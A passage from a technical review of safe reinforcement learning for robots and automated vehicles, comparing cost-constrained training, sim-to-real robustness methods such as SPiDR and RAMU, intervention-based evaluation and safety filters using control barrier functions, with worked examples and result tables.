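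The rule can also be too strict. If every episode has a cost of 6, the tail average is only 6, but the sum is 12 and the multiplier rises. The published results don't show whether the trained policy met the limit in simulation, because its mean cost of 1.52 guarantees only that the tail average is no higher than 15.2.

In simulation, collisions fell from 12% to 1.7% when He and colleagues changed the constraint from the worst nine-tenths of episodes to the worst tenth. A method that limits the average cost produced the policy with the lowest mean cost, 1.17, but that policy collided in 4% of runs. The team reports no collision rates on the real robot for other methods, so the robot trials don't show whether constraining the worst episodes made the robot safer than limiting the average would have.

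The safety rate comes from a check after training. For each state the robot visited, a program called POLAR calculates the range of actions the policy could choose if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. From that range, the team takes the lowest, middle and highest forward speed and turning rate, which gives nine combinations. A simple motion model predicts where each combination would take the robot over one control step. The state counts as safe if none of the nine brings the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

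The test covers only single steps, and He and colleagues say it does not prove that a whole run is safe. It leaves out delays, wheel slip and any sensor error larger than 0.01, all of which could make a real robot collide more often. The test takes about 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, which is too slow to use while the robot is moving. A run therefore contains about 90 states, so at a safety rate of 99.2%, an average of 0.7 states per run fail.

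Averaging over states also hides collisions. In the real runs that ended in a collision, 91.0% of states still passed the check, and only 8% of runs ended that way, so the failing states in those runs barely affect the overall figure. The 0.6% bound for 500 runs doesn't apply here either, because it requires that no run has a violation and there were 40 collisions.

He and colleagues simulated a square arena, 10 metres on each side, with eight cylindrical obstacles, and gave the laboratory a similar layout. But they trained the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, a smaller robot than the Jackal. They attribute the lower success rate partly to sensor noise and motor delays, but the change of robot may also have contributed. Because the layout was familiar, the trials provide little evidence of how the policy would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

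### What reinforcement learning did on the full-size vehicles

The three full-size systems gave reinforcement learning very different roles. On Huang and colleagues' van, a network trained with soft actor-critic in CARLA set the curvature of the path and a target speed 20 times a second. Its inputs were a top-down map, the van's own speed and steering, and a route that someone had recorded beforehand by driving it. A ready-made neural network labelled the road, vehicles and other objects in the image from a single front camera, and a geometric calculation projected the labels onto the ground to make the map. Ordinary controllers turned the curvature and target speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. In training, the reward included a collision penalty and scores from models that compare images with text to rate how dangerous a scene is. During the real trials, the team ran those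 models only for analysis.

A separate safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h and could apply the brakes. In the published pseudocode, it brakes when the van strays too far from the lane centre or an obstacle comes within a set radius. It is therefore hard to say how much of the safe driving in the real trials came from the policy. A stop in front of a pedestrian, for example, could have come from the policy, the safety layer or both. When the team replayed recordings from the van, the policy's speed command was about 32 km/h on a clear road and 30 km/h when the software detected a hazard such as a pedestrian. Huang and colleagues treat the replay only as a check that the policy reacts, because its actions can't change what happens next in a recording.

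Steinecker and colleagues trained their policy with PPO for a billion steps on computer-generated maps. The policy set how quickly the acceleration and steering rate changed. Its commands moved a virtual car in an onboard simulator, and conventional controllers made the real vehicle follow the virtual one. When the team sent the commands directly to the real vehicle, it failed to take the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. The policy therefore determined the path and speed, while the controllers compensated for many of the differences between simulated and real motion.

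The same policy drove both vehicles, which weighed 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. On a simpler track, their paths were 12 cm apart on average when each used its own sensors, and 8 cm apart when both received the same digital map. The average difference in speed fell from 0.32 to 0.15 m/s. Sharing the map left each vehicle's mass, steering and other hardware unchanged, so a substantial part of the difference came from perception. This comparison between two real vehicles does not measure how far either one departed from the simulation.

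In *TreeIRL*, a search program and a neural network drove the car, rather than a reinforcement learning policy. At each planning step, the search program looked ahead by up to 8 seconds and proposed 100 trajectories, and the network picked the one that looked most human. The team trained this network on 1,360 hours of human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward people seem to follow when they drive.

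Tomov and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO and tried it in simulation, both on its own and as a guide for the search. They left it out because it was overly cautious and slow. Using it to look ahead took 570 to 912 milliseconds per plan, compared with 10 milliseconds for the version they chose. The road results are useful for comparing simulation with reality, but they are not evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can drive safely on public roads.

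### Distance from the lane centre

None of the five studies reports the average distance from a lane centre on hardware. Steinecker and colleagues report the closest measure, a mean deviation from the planned waypoints of 0.96 metres for one vehicle and 1.06 metres for the other. Both would exceed a lane limit of 0.2 metres, but the waypoints were only a rough guide. Some led through poles, bushes or barriers, so the vehicle had to deviate from them to avoid a collision, as with the parked vehicle in the running example.

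The reward in *MILER* gave less credit for progress as the vehicle moved away from the waypoints, and an episode ended if it strayed more than 25 metres from them. *MILER* does not report a mean deviation for simulated driving, so readers can't tell from the real-world figures whether the vehicle strayed further than it had in training. The team had a digital map of the simpler track and could have simulated a drive on it to get a comparable figure.

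Huang and colleagues set a lateral limit on the real van in the safety layer, not in training. The van had to stay within 0.8 metres of the detected lane centre. This limit would let a 2-metre-wide vehicle in a 3.5-metre lane cross the line slightly, since it touches the line at 0.75 metres. In CARLA, an episode ended only at a deviation of 3 metres.

The 0.8-metre check also depends on the top-down map the software makes from the camera image. On 200 simulated frames, the lane markings in this map overlapped with the true ones by less than 1%. Thin lines overlap poorly even when they are only slightly out of place, so the low overlap may exaggerate the error in lane position. A record of deviation based on this map would still need an independent check. The trial results include counts of successes and interventions but no measurements of deviation.

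Tomov and colleagues planned only the car's speed. They assumed the car was on the lane's centre line and left any sideways correction to other software. The two Jackal studies had no lanes. Gao and colleagues trained with a lane limit but reported no measured deviation for their Duckiebot demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the limit held on the robot.

### Interventions in place of cost

On a full-size vehicle, a safety driver usually takes over before a crash. Tomov and colleagues say that the number of collisions on the road will therefore always be zero, so they count takeovers instead. A takeover reflects the driver's judgement that something bad was about to happen, so counting takeovers measures neither collisions nor the amount of cost.

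The results of the van trials depend on which events are counted. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials in each scenario and counted successes, safety violations and stagnations. A violation meant that the safety driver stepped in to prevent a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and stagnation meant that the van stayed safe but did not finish in time.

The van succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when following another vehicle, 16 of 20 when passing a static obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. Each failure was either a violation or a stagnation. The stop-sign trials had four violations and one stagnation.

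Four interventions in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Samples of this size can still reveal large differences. A second policy, whose reward used a simpler way of judging danger, needed 16 interventions at the stop sign. If the two policies were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. When following another vehicle, the second policy succeeded in 14 trials and the first in 18, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four.

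However, Huang and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward for use on the van. They attribute the gap between the two policies to the rewards, but part of it could come from random variation between training runs, which made a large difference in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments.

Studies can also count the same event differently. Steinecker and colleagues report that their whole test was free of interventions, including the lap on which the vehicle stopped at the narrow gap. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, that lap would have counted as stagnation. A policy that stops whenever it is unsure can therefore complete few trips and still need no interventions.

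The simulated success rates aren't directly comparable with the van results either. On dense city routes in CARLA, the same policy succeeded in only 8 of 30 episodes, or 27%. Nine episodes ended in a collision, and 13 ended when the car ran a red light. In the real scenarios, the policy succeeded in 49 of 60 trials, or 82%, but Huang and colleagues explain that these scenarios were slower and much simpler. To measure the sim-to-real gap, the team would have needed to run the same three scenarios in the simulator.

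Tomov and colleagues compared four planners over far more driving, testing each in simulation and on the road. DriveIRL uses a learned network to choose from a fixed set of trajectories, and DriveIRL-Safe does the same after removing trajectories likely to cause a collision. MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search without the network, and TreeIRL combines the search with the network.

| Planner | Front collisions per simulation | Miles on the road | Takeovers for safety | Miles per takeover |
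|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 0.05 | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 0.03 | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| MCTS | 0.04 | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |

The simulated collision rates differ by only 2 percentage points, but TreeIRL drove more than 12 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL. DriveIRL-Safe had the same simulated collision rate as TreeIRL but needed a takeover more than twice as often. The two measures count different events under different conditions. The 717 simulations replayed situations the team had picked for their difficulty, while the road miles included ordinary traffic.

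Takeover counts also depend on the driver, since a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one even if the policy drives in exactly the same way. When Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeover, a substantial number of cases did not end in a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect how safe the car feels to a passenger. That makes takeovers a reasonable measure of trust, but a poor substitute for a collision cost.

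To turn interventions into a collision rate, we'd need to know how many would have ended in a crash. At the stop sign, the driver intervened in 20% of trials. If a share $q$ of those would have ended in a crash, the collision rate without a driver would be $0.2q$. The policy would meet a limit of 0.02 only if $q$ were 10% or less. Re-simulating each intervention can estimate $q$, but the estimate depends on the simulator whose accuracy is in question.

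Interventions are an even worse substitute for a lane cost. A safety driver is likely to intervene when a crash seems close, but may let a car drift over the line on an empty road. The car could then exceed its lane-departure limit on every trip without any interventions.

If a team does record the training cost on the vehicle, driver takeovers distort the average because they cut off the cost that would have followed. If the driver of the example car takes over five metres before the parked vehicle, the collision cost for that run is zero, the same as for a perfect pass, so the most dangerous runs can lower the measured average.

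One remedy is to report a range whose lower end is the recorded cost and whose upper end assumes the highest possible cost for every remaining step of an interrupted run. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, four interventions in 20 runs with no recorded collisions give an average cost between 0 and 0.2. If each of 1,000 steps can have a cost of up to 1, a single run interrupted near the start raises the upper end of the average over 20 runs by up to 50. That is twice the Jackal's limit of 25, so one early takeover can leave it unclear whether the limit was met.

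## Putting the simulator's error into the cost

The simulation margin that Tangri and Calliess describe allows for the same error everywhere on the road, but a simulator may predict steady driving on a straight road almost perfectly and a hard swerve badly. SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, instead adds to the cost wherever simulators with different physical parameters predict different next states. It builds on domain randomization, which on its own can produce a policy that exceeds its cost limit on the real vehicle.

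### Why an average over simulators is not enough

Domain randomization draws the parameters of each simulator, $\xi$, from a distribution $\mu$. With a cost limit added, training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_R^{\xi}(\pi)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\right]\le d,$$

where $J_R^{\xi}$ and $J_C^{\xi}$ are the reward and cost returns in simulator $\xi$. The limit applies to the average over simulators, but the real car drives on one particular road.

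Suppose a designer trains the example car in two equally likely simulators, one with a dry road and one with a wet road, under a limit of 0.02 crashes per episode. The car can pass the parked vehicle fast or slowly.

| Way of passing | Crash rate, dry simulator | Crash rate, wet simulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Slow | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

Both ways of passing meet the 2% crash limit on average across the simulators, but passing fast earns more reward, so the policy learns to pass fast. On a wet real road, the car then crashes in 4% of episodes, twice the limit. If only a quarter of the simulators had wet roads, the car could crash in 8% of wet episodes and still average 2%, as long as it never crashed in dry ones.

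Enforcing the limit separately in each simulator would rule out always passing fast, but it wouldn't help if the real road were more slippery than the road in either simulator. As and colleagues construct a small case in which all the simulators make the same mistake. In one version, the policy chooses between two actions at the start. In every simulator, the first action has a 55% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, and the second has a 50% chance. In reality, the chances are 60% and 55%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 54.5, which is the simulated cost return of the first action. The policy learns to take that action because it meets the limit in simulation and earns more reward, but its real cost return is 59.4. Changing how often each simulator appears in training makes no difference.

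*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) measured how much the choice of randomized parameter matters. It tested policies for five simulated robot tasks under altered physics. Policies trained in a single simulator met the cost limit in 51% of tests. Domain randomization raised this to 76% when it varied the same parameter as the test, but only to 55% when it varied a different one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that even methods that adjust the randomization ranges automatically during training cover only the parameters someone selected.

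### From an unknown error to a penalty

SPiDR starts from an upper bound on the real cost return:

$$J_C(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\right]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[W_\xi(s,a)\right].$$

The first term is the average cost that domain randomization already limits. In the second, $W_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. The inner average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in simulator $\xi$. The constant $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in the starting state.

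A small prediction error adds little to this bound, but it can add a lot to the total-variation bound. If every prediction is off by 1 millimetre, $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_C$ is 1 per metre, the second term is $99\times0.001\approx0.1$. Lobel and Parr's bound was 80 for a similar error.

Since the second term is an average over the same states as the cost, a designer could add the error at each step to the cost itself and leave the rest of the training unchanged. But nobody can calculate $W_\xi$ without data from the real car, and $L_C$ is also unknown. As and colleagues therefore replace the whole term with a measure of disagreement. From the same state and action, $n$ randomized simulators each predict a next state, $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and the penalised cost is

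$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\left(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\right),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of simulator $i$'s prediction, such as sideways position or speed. The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed number that the designer chooses, not the Lagrange multiplier.

In the two-simulator example, suppose the predicted sideways positions after one step differ by 4 centimetres when the car passes fast and by 1 centimetre when it passes slowly, giving variances of 0.0004 and 0.000025 m². If the fast manoeuvre takes 10 steps, the slow one takes 20 and $\lambda$ is 10 per m², the undiscounted costs per episode are as follows.

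| Way of passing | Average simulated cost | Penalty | Penalised cost | Real cost on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Slow | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With a limit of 0.02 on the penalised cost, the car can no longer pass fast every time, but it could still do so in one episode out of nine. On the wet road, this would give an overall crash rate of 1.8%.

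The units affect the result, because $v$ adds variances in position, speed and angle. Recording speed in km/h instead of m/s would multiply speed's contribution to the penalty by about 13. Also, each simulator contributes one sampled next state, so $v$ includes any random motion in the simulators, even if they all model it the same way.

### The training loop

SPiDR changes only how the simulator calculates the cost:

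1. Draw a batch of simulators with random parameters, and for each of them a further group of $n$ simulators.
2. Let the policy choose an action in each simulator of the batch, and record the next state, reward and cost.
3. Give the same state and action to the $n$ simulators in the group, and calculate $v$ from their predictions.
4. Store the reward and the penalised cost, then continue from the next state that the original simulator produced.
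5. Pass the recorded episodes to any constrained training method, with the original limit $d$.

As and colleagues used this loop with both soft actor-critic and PPO, and with solvers including CRPO and a Lagrange multiplier. On three simulated robot tasks, groups of eight or more simulators kept the policies within their limits, and training took only slightly longer for groups of up to 32.

The policy doesn't need to know the full state. In one test, a policy learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, while the simulators calculated the disagreement from the exact state. The policy stayed within its limit when the team changed the physics. A driving policy that steers from a camera could be trained the same way, although the penalty would cover errors in the car's motion but not in the images.

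### What the guarantee requires

As and colleagues prove that a policy which solves the penalised problem keeps its real cost return at or below $d$. By the bound above, the real cost return is no larger than the penalised cost return in simulation, which the solution keeps within that limit. The theorem uses the true mismatch in the penalty, so it applies to the algorithm only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the penalty it replaces.

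The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the penalised limit and that training finds one. As the MetaDrive results showed, training often ends with the cost above the limit even in the simulator.

Another assumption is that $L_C$ is finite. Taken literally, an indicator cost violates this because it jumps from 0 to 1 at an obstacle's edge. Smoothing the edge over 5 centimetres would make $L_C$ at least about 20 per metre. The 1-millimetre error would then add about 2 to the bound, a hundred times the limit of 0.02 in the example.

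In an appendix, the team shows that, with high probability, the mismatch is at most a multiple of $v$, plus terms for the remaining difference between simulators and reality and for the limited number of simulators. Those terms don't shrink with $v$, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover them too. The proof assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, so it excludes the case where all the simulators agree but are wrong.

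It also assumes a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real next states and the mixture of simulated ones. This divergence is finite only if the randomized simulators can produce every next state that can occur in reality. Simulators without random motion or tyre slip would fail this condition for a car that slides. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) describes a related restriction in earlier work, where transfer was safe only if the new environment preserved the dynamics relevant to safety.

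As and colleagues compared the average penalty with the actual difference in cost between training and test simulators on six tasks. The penalty was larger on all six, though only barely on a walking humanoid. This supports the values of $\lambda$ they used, but a designer can't run the same check on a real car before driving it.

### The race car

The main hardware test ran the RaceCar task described earlier on a real remote-controlled car, with the same cost for driving into obstacles or leaving the arena. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position and heading, and a filter estimated its speed. Because the obstacles stayed in known positions, the team could calculate the training cost on the real car. The team ran each policy for five trials from roughly the same starting point and reports averages over five training seeds.

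Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the car, by a margin that As and colleagues call dramatic. SPiDR's policies met it in both. The team plots the costs but doesn't give exact values. They also ran ten trials per policy on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, with a cost for bending any joint too close to the end of its range. Domain randomization again exceeded the cost limit, and SPiDR met it.

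SPiDR's policies also earned more reward on the real car, because policies trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal. As and colleagues attribute the difference to SPiDR's slower driving. Slower driving may also explain much of the difference in cost, since the cost of hitting an obstacle rises with speed. The randomized parameters included the throttle setting that limits the car's speed, so the simulators' predictions probably differed most when the policy accelerated hard. A simple penalty on speed might have had a similar effect, but the team didn't test one.

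Motion capture makes the cost measurement reliable, but it gives the policy a far better position estimate than a car on a road would have. The trials therefore test whether SPiDR handles errors in the simulator's model of the car's motion, but they hardly test how it handles sensor errors. They also used one fixed layout, with no lanes or other vehicles.

In a simulated version of the task, the training simulators used a simple model of the car that left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included those forces and a detailed motor model. SPiDR met the limit in the test simulator despite these differences, but domain randomization, RAMU (described below) and training in a single simulator did not.

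No throttle setting reproduces a sliding tyre, so the disagreement among the training simulators did not directly measure the error caused by sliding. SPiDR may have succeeded because both the disagreement and the sliding increase with speed. If so, it could miss an error that is largest where the simulators agree, such as one caused by a slope that pulls a slow-moving car sideways.

### A stricter limit or a wider range

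A designer could also leave the cost unchanged and train with a lower limit. In simulation, As and colleagues trained policies with limits of 7.5 and 0, then tested them on the real race car. Both limits lowered the cost on the car, but neither kept it within the original limit.

The failure at zero is stronger evidence of a training problem than of a flaw in using a margin. The solver never found a policy that met the zero limit, which is consistent with the problems with zero limits described earlier. The team also tried only these two limits, compared with four non-zero values of $\lambda$ for SPiDR, so a limit between 0 and 7.5 might have worked.

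A penalty that varies with the state can still be better than a stricter limit. In the two-simulator example, lowering the limit to 0.01 would have ruled out fast passing. But if fast and slow passing had both crashed in 1% of simulated episodes, no stricter limit could have separated them. Disagreement between the simulators could have told them apart, because the outcome of fast passing depends more on grip. A stricter limit also requires extra caution where the simulator is accurate.

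The team also tested whether wider randomization would make the penalty unnecessary. In the simulated race-car task, they widened the throttle range in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with domain randomization broke the limit in the test simulator at every width. All the ranges have the same midpoint, so widening them adds slower cars as well as faster ones, and the average cost may not rise much. Even the widest range does not account for tyre forces. As and colleagues accept that wider ranges could improve safety on some problems, but consider a penalty necessary when safety must be ensured.

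### Choosing the penalty weight on the real system

As and colleagues describe SPiDR as zero-shot, and its training meets the usual definition. However, the designer uses the hardware to choose $\lambda$. The designer first records the typical size of $v$ in simulation and picks a range of weights that makes $\lambda v$ about as large as the ordinary cost. The designer then tests the largest weight on the real system and lowers it until the real cost is close to the limit. On the race car, the team tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, plus 0 for plain domain randomization, and 45 gave a policy that met the limit and reached the goal.

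They reply to this objection that a large enough first value of $\lambda$ makes the first deployment safe, so real data are needed only to improve performance. This is logically sound, because raising $\lambda$ can only raise the penalised cost of a given policy. But simulation alone can't show whether the first value is large enough. They suggest relying on prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is, but the designer of a new vehicle may lack that knowledge.

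The search can also remove the margin the penalty provided. If the designer keeps lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost is just below the limit, a few lucky runs can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. Each lower value produces a new, less cautious policy, and the designer learns that a value is too low when that policy breaks the limit on the real vehicle.

Tangri and Calliess compared their method with SPiDR, and note that they had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each target environment. The targets were also simulators, with different physics from the training simulators. To tune the penalty, they followed the same procedure, lowering $\lambda$ in steps and testing each value on three random versions of the target.

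| Task | First value suggested by the procedure | Value after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot with a speed limit | 7 | 0.1 |
| Robot avoiding hazard areas | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Crossing a frozen lake with icy tiles | 120 | 5 |

SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks with the tuned values, but earned less reward than their method. The tuned values are about 7 to 70 times smaller than the suggested ones, so the size of $v$ in simulation poorly predicted the weight each task needed.

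On the frozen lake, the suggested value was too large for any policy to meet the penalised limit, in which case CRPO takes only cost-lowering steps. In the running example, this happens when $\lambda$ exceeds 20, because even slow passing then has a cost above 0.02, and the only option left is to stop behind the parked vehicle. Starting with a high $\lambda$ is therefore safest when the designer can accept a first policy that does nothing useful. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that some policy meets the penalised limit.

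### Planning for worse dynamics

Robust constrained training deals with the same problem by requiring the policy to meet the limit under the worst dynamics in a chosen set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_R^{p}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_C^{p}(\pi)\le d.$$

This is hard to solve, because training has to search for the worst dynamics while the policy keeps changing. The dynamics that reduce reward the most may also differ from those that increase cost the most. For the example car, a weak engine might reduce progress the most, while poor grip might cause the most crashes.

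Queeney and Benosman avoid this search in RAMU, short for "risk-averse model uncertainty". RAMU needs only one training simulator. After each step from state $s$ to $s'$, it makes several altered versions of the next state,

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

with a separate random $x$ for each component of the state. In their experiments, $x$ lay between −0.2 and 0.2. If the example car moves 1 metre forward in a step, the altered versions put it between 0.8 and 1.2 metres ahead. The program estimates the future cost from each version, sorts the estimates and gives the worst ones more weight.

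With five versions of the dynamics, RAMU's chosen weighting gives the highest cost estimate about 46% of the weight and the lowest about 6%. For estimates of 0.12, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.04 and RAMU's weighted average is 0.068. The policy must then keep this higher figure within the limit. RAMU raises the estimated cost where altered dynamics would be more dangerous, whereas SPiDR raises it wherever the simulators' predictions differ, even if the difference is harmless.

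In the tests with altered physics, RAMU's policies met the limit 80% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary constrained training. A version of RAMU that gave the altered next states equal weight reached 74%, so most of the improvement came from including those states, and less from emphasising the worst of them. Domain randomization over the right parameter reached 76%, and a method in which an adversary occasionally replaced the policy's action during training reached 82%. With five training seeds per task, the differences among the four methods that improved on ordinary training are too small to rank them, and all four exceeded the limit in roughly a fifth or more of the tests.

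Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to limiting the cost under the worst reweighting of the altered dynamics. RAMU still lacks formal safety guarantees, according to As and colleagues. Both claims can be true if As and colleagues mean guarantees for the real system, because the proof covers only dynamics that the designer's alterations can produce. The formula above scales each movement up or down, so a car that drives exactly straight in the simulator doesn't drift sideways in any altered version. RAMU would therefore not prepare the policy for a crosswind or a sloping road that pushes the car off a straight course.

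As and colleagues found that RAMU and SPiDR performed similarly on simulated robot tasks with altered parameters, but only SPiDR met the limit in the simulated race-car test. On the real four-legged robot, RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, while SPiDR also used domain randomization. As and colleagues think this difference explains much of RAMU's failure and suggest combining RAMU with randomized simulators, which they did not test.

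## Enforcing the limits after training

A penalty like SPiDR's affects how a policy trains but does not check its actions on the road. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes while driving and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. A *deployment test* comes earlier and uses data from the real vehicle to determine whether a new policy may drive. The filter applies at every step, like a state-wise constraint, while the test described below limits the expected cost return.

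### Checking one action

A filter predicts where the vehicle will go if it takes the proposed action, and checks this trajectory against limits on distance or lane position. If the trajectory breaks a limit, the filter searches for another action that doesn't. The prediction often comes from model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one, then plans again.

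The limit can take the form of a *control barrier function* $h$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. From one step to the next, the filter requires

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge\rho\,h(x_k),\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the car may use at most 10% of its remaining margin in one step. It can keep approaching the boundary but never cross it, as long as the predictions are correct.

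Suppose the example car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. If the gap is $d$ metres and the car's speed is $v$ m/s, the barrier function is $h=d-2v$. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, 32 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s, so $h=2$. After a step of 0.1 seconds, $h$ must be at least 1.8.

| Proposed acceleration | Gap after the step | Speed after the step | New value of $h$ | Allowed? |
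|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 31.695 m | 15.10 m/s | 1.495 | No |
| 0 | 31.700 m | 15.00 m/s | 1.700 | No |
| −0.5 m/s² | 31.703 m | 14.95 m/s | 1.803 | Yes |

If the policy proposes to accelerate, a filter that changes the action as little as possible brakes at about 0.5 m/s² instead. With $\rho=0$, the filter would allow all three actions and brake harder later.

A lane limit works the same way. If the car touches the line at a deviation of 0.8 metres, the barrier function is $h=0.8-\lvert e\rvert$. With $\rho=0.9$ and ten steps per second, a car 0.2 metres from the line may drift towards it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The limit would also stop the car from passing the parked vehicle, so the designer has to suspend it under the same conditions as the lane cost.

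Checking a single step may catch a problem too late, because a car can't stop a sideways drift in 0.1 seconds. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR-Flow, a system that therefore requires the barrier condition to hold at every step of the predicted trajectory. The trajectory must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the modelled vehicle safe. These checks have to run while the vehicle moves, so they can't be as slow as the one He and colleagues used on their robot policies.

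Sometimes no action is acceptable. If a vehicle at 12 m/s cuts in 5 metres ahead of the example car, $h$ drops to −25. To raise it to −22.5 in one step, the car would have to brake at almost 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can do. The filter then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

### Merging from a ramp

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a cost limit. Twice a second, the policy chooses whether the car should move left, move right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. An MPC program then works out how the car would carry out this choice, and the filter uses the predicted position five steps ahead.

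The filter makes the car slow down instead of moving left if the car's predicted position lies on a stretch of road that another vehicle would soon cover at constant speed. It also makes the car slow down when a vehicle beside it is in the target lane, and it cancels a move to the right after the car has merged. The MPC program then carries out the approved action.

The team trained its policies in medium traffic and tested each in 400 simulated episodes at each of three traffic densities. For the last row of the table, the team also changed training to estimate future reward and cost from several recorded steps instead of one.

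| Policy | Average cost in high / medium / low density | Collision rate in high / medium / low density |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit, no filter | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.3% / 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Cost limit and filter | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 1.0% / 0.8% / 0.3% |
| Cost limit, filter and multi-step estimates | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.3% / 0.5% / 0.5% |

The filter halved the average cost in light traffic and cut it by more than 90% in dense traffic, but it didn't clearly reduce collisions. The collision rates correspond to roughly 5, 8 and 5 collisions in 1,200 episodes, and chance could easily produce those differences. One likely reason is that the cost also covers predicted collisions, an occupied target lane and unnecessary manoeuvres. The filter's rules prevent some of these events, so the cost can fall even if the car crashes just as often.

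Li, Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that the filter lowers expected future cost, but it assumes that the replacement action leads to lower cost at every later step, which is most of what the proof needs to show. The filter never checks whether slowing down is itself safe, for example when another vehicle is close behind.

One method sets its cost limit between 0 and 0.1, depending on the traffic density and how much risk the passenger accepts. In a comparison of limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, a limit of 0.01 gave both the lowest cost and the highest reward. A passenger who accepts more risk would therefore seem to gain nothing from a looser limit.

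### A table of permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter based on safe distances similar to those in RSS. The filter checks the distance to the vehicles in front and behind, in the car's own lane and in the next one. A 16-row table, with one row per combination of results, lists which of four actions are allowed: speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lane.

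If the table forbids the action selected by the main network, a second network, trained without that action, selects another. If the table forbids that action too, a third network selects one of the remaining two. The full system has 11 networks to cover the possible combinations of forbidden actions.

A simpler filter picks the highest-valued action that passes the safety check. In ordinary two-lane traffic, both filters prevented all collisions in the test. In adversarial traffic, where other vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane, the system with several networks avoided a collision in 92.9% of episodes, while the simpler filter did so in 38.0%. How a filter chooses a replacement action can therefore matter greatly, even when both filters aim to keep a safe distance.

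Yan and colleagues report that, on a road with more than two lanes, the car had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of episodes in adversarial traffic. Forced lane changes are hard for this kind of filter because a vehicle that cuts in can break the safe distance before the car can react. If the vehicles in front and behind are both too close and the next lane isn't clear, the table only allows the car to hold its speed. This protects the car from being hit from behind, but the car can still hit a vehicle that brakes in front of it.

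The team reports no collisions during training, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.1% of test episodes that ended in a collision in the same adversarial two-lane traffic. The speeds were also low for a highway. The car had a top speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s.

Neither this system nor the merging policy drove a real vehicle. Yan and colleagues used a motion platform with virtual reality, on which ten people drove for comparison, but CARLA simulated the road and traffic. The simulator gave the filter the exact positions of the other vehicles.

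### The filter's own sim-to-real gap

The main objection to safety filters is that they depend on a model and on perception, and both can be wrong on a real vehicle. Li, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores forces, friction and inertia, which makes it unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic conditions. Perception errors can be worse, because the filter often relies on the same faulty estimates as the policy. In the earlier example, the misaligned camera is off by 0.2 metres, so a filter that keeps the estimated deviation within 0.8 metres allows a true deviation of 1 metre.

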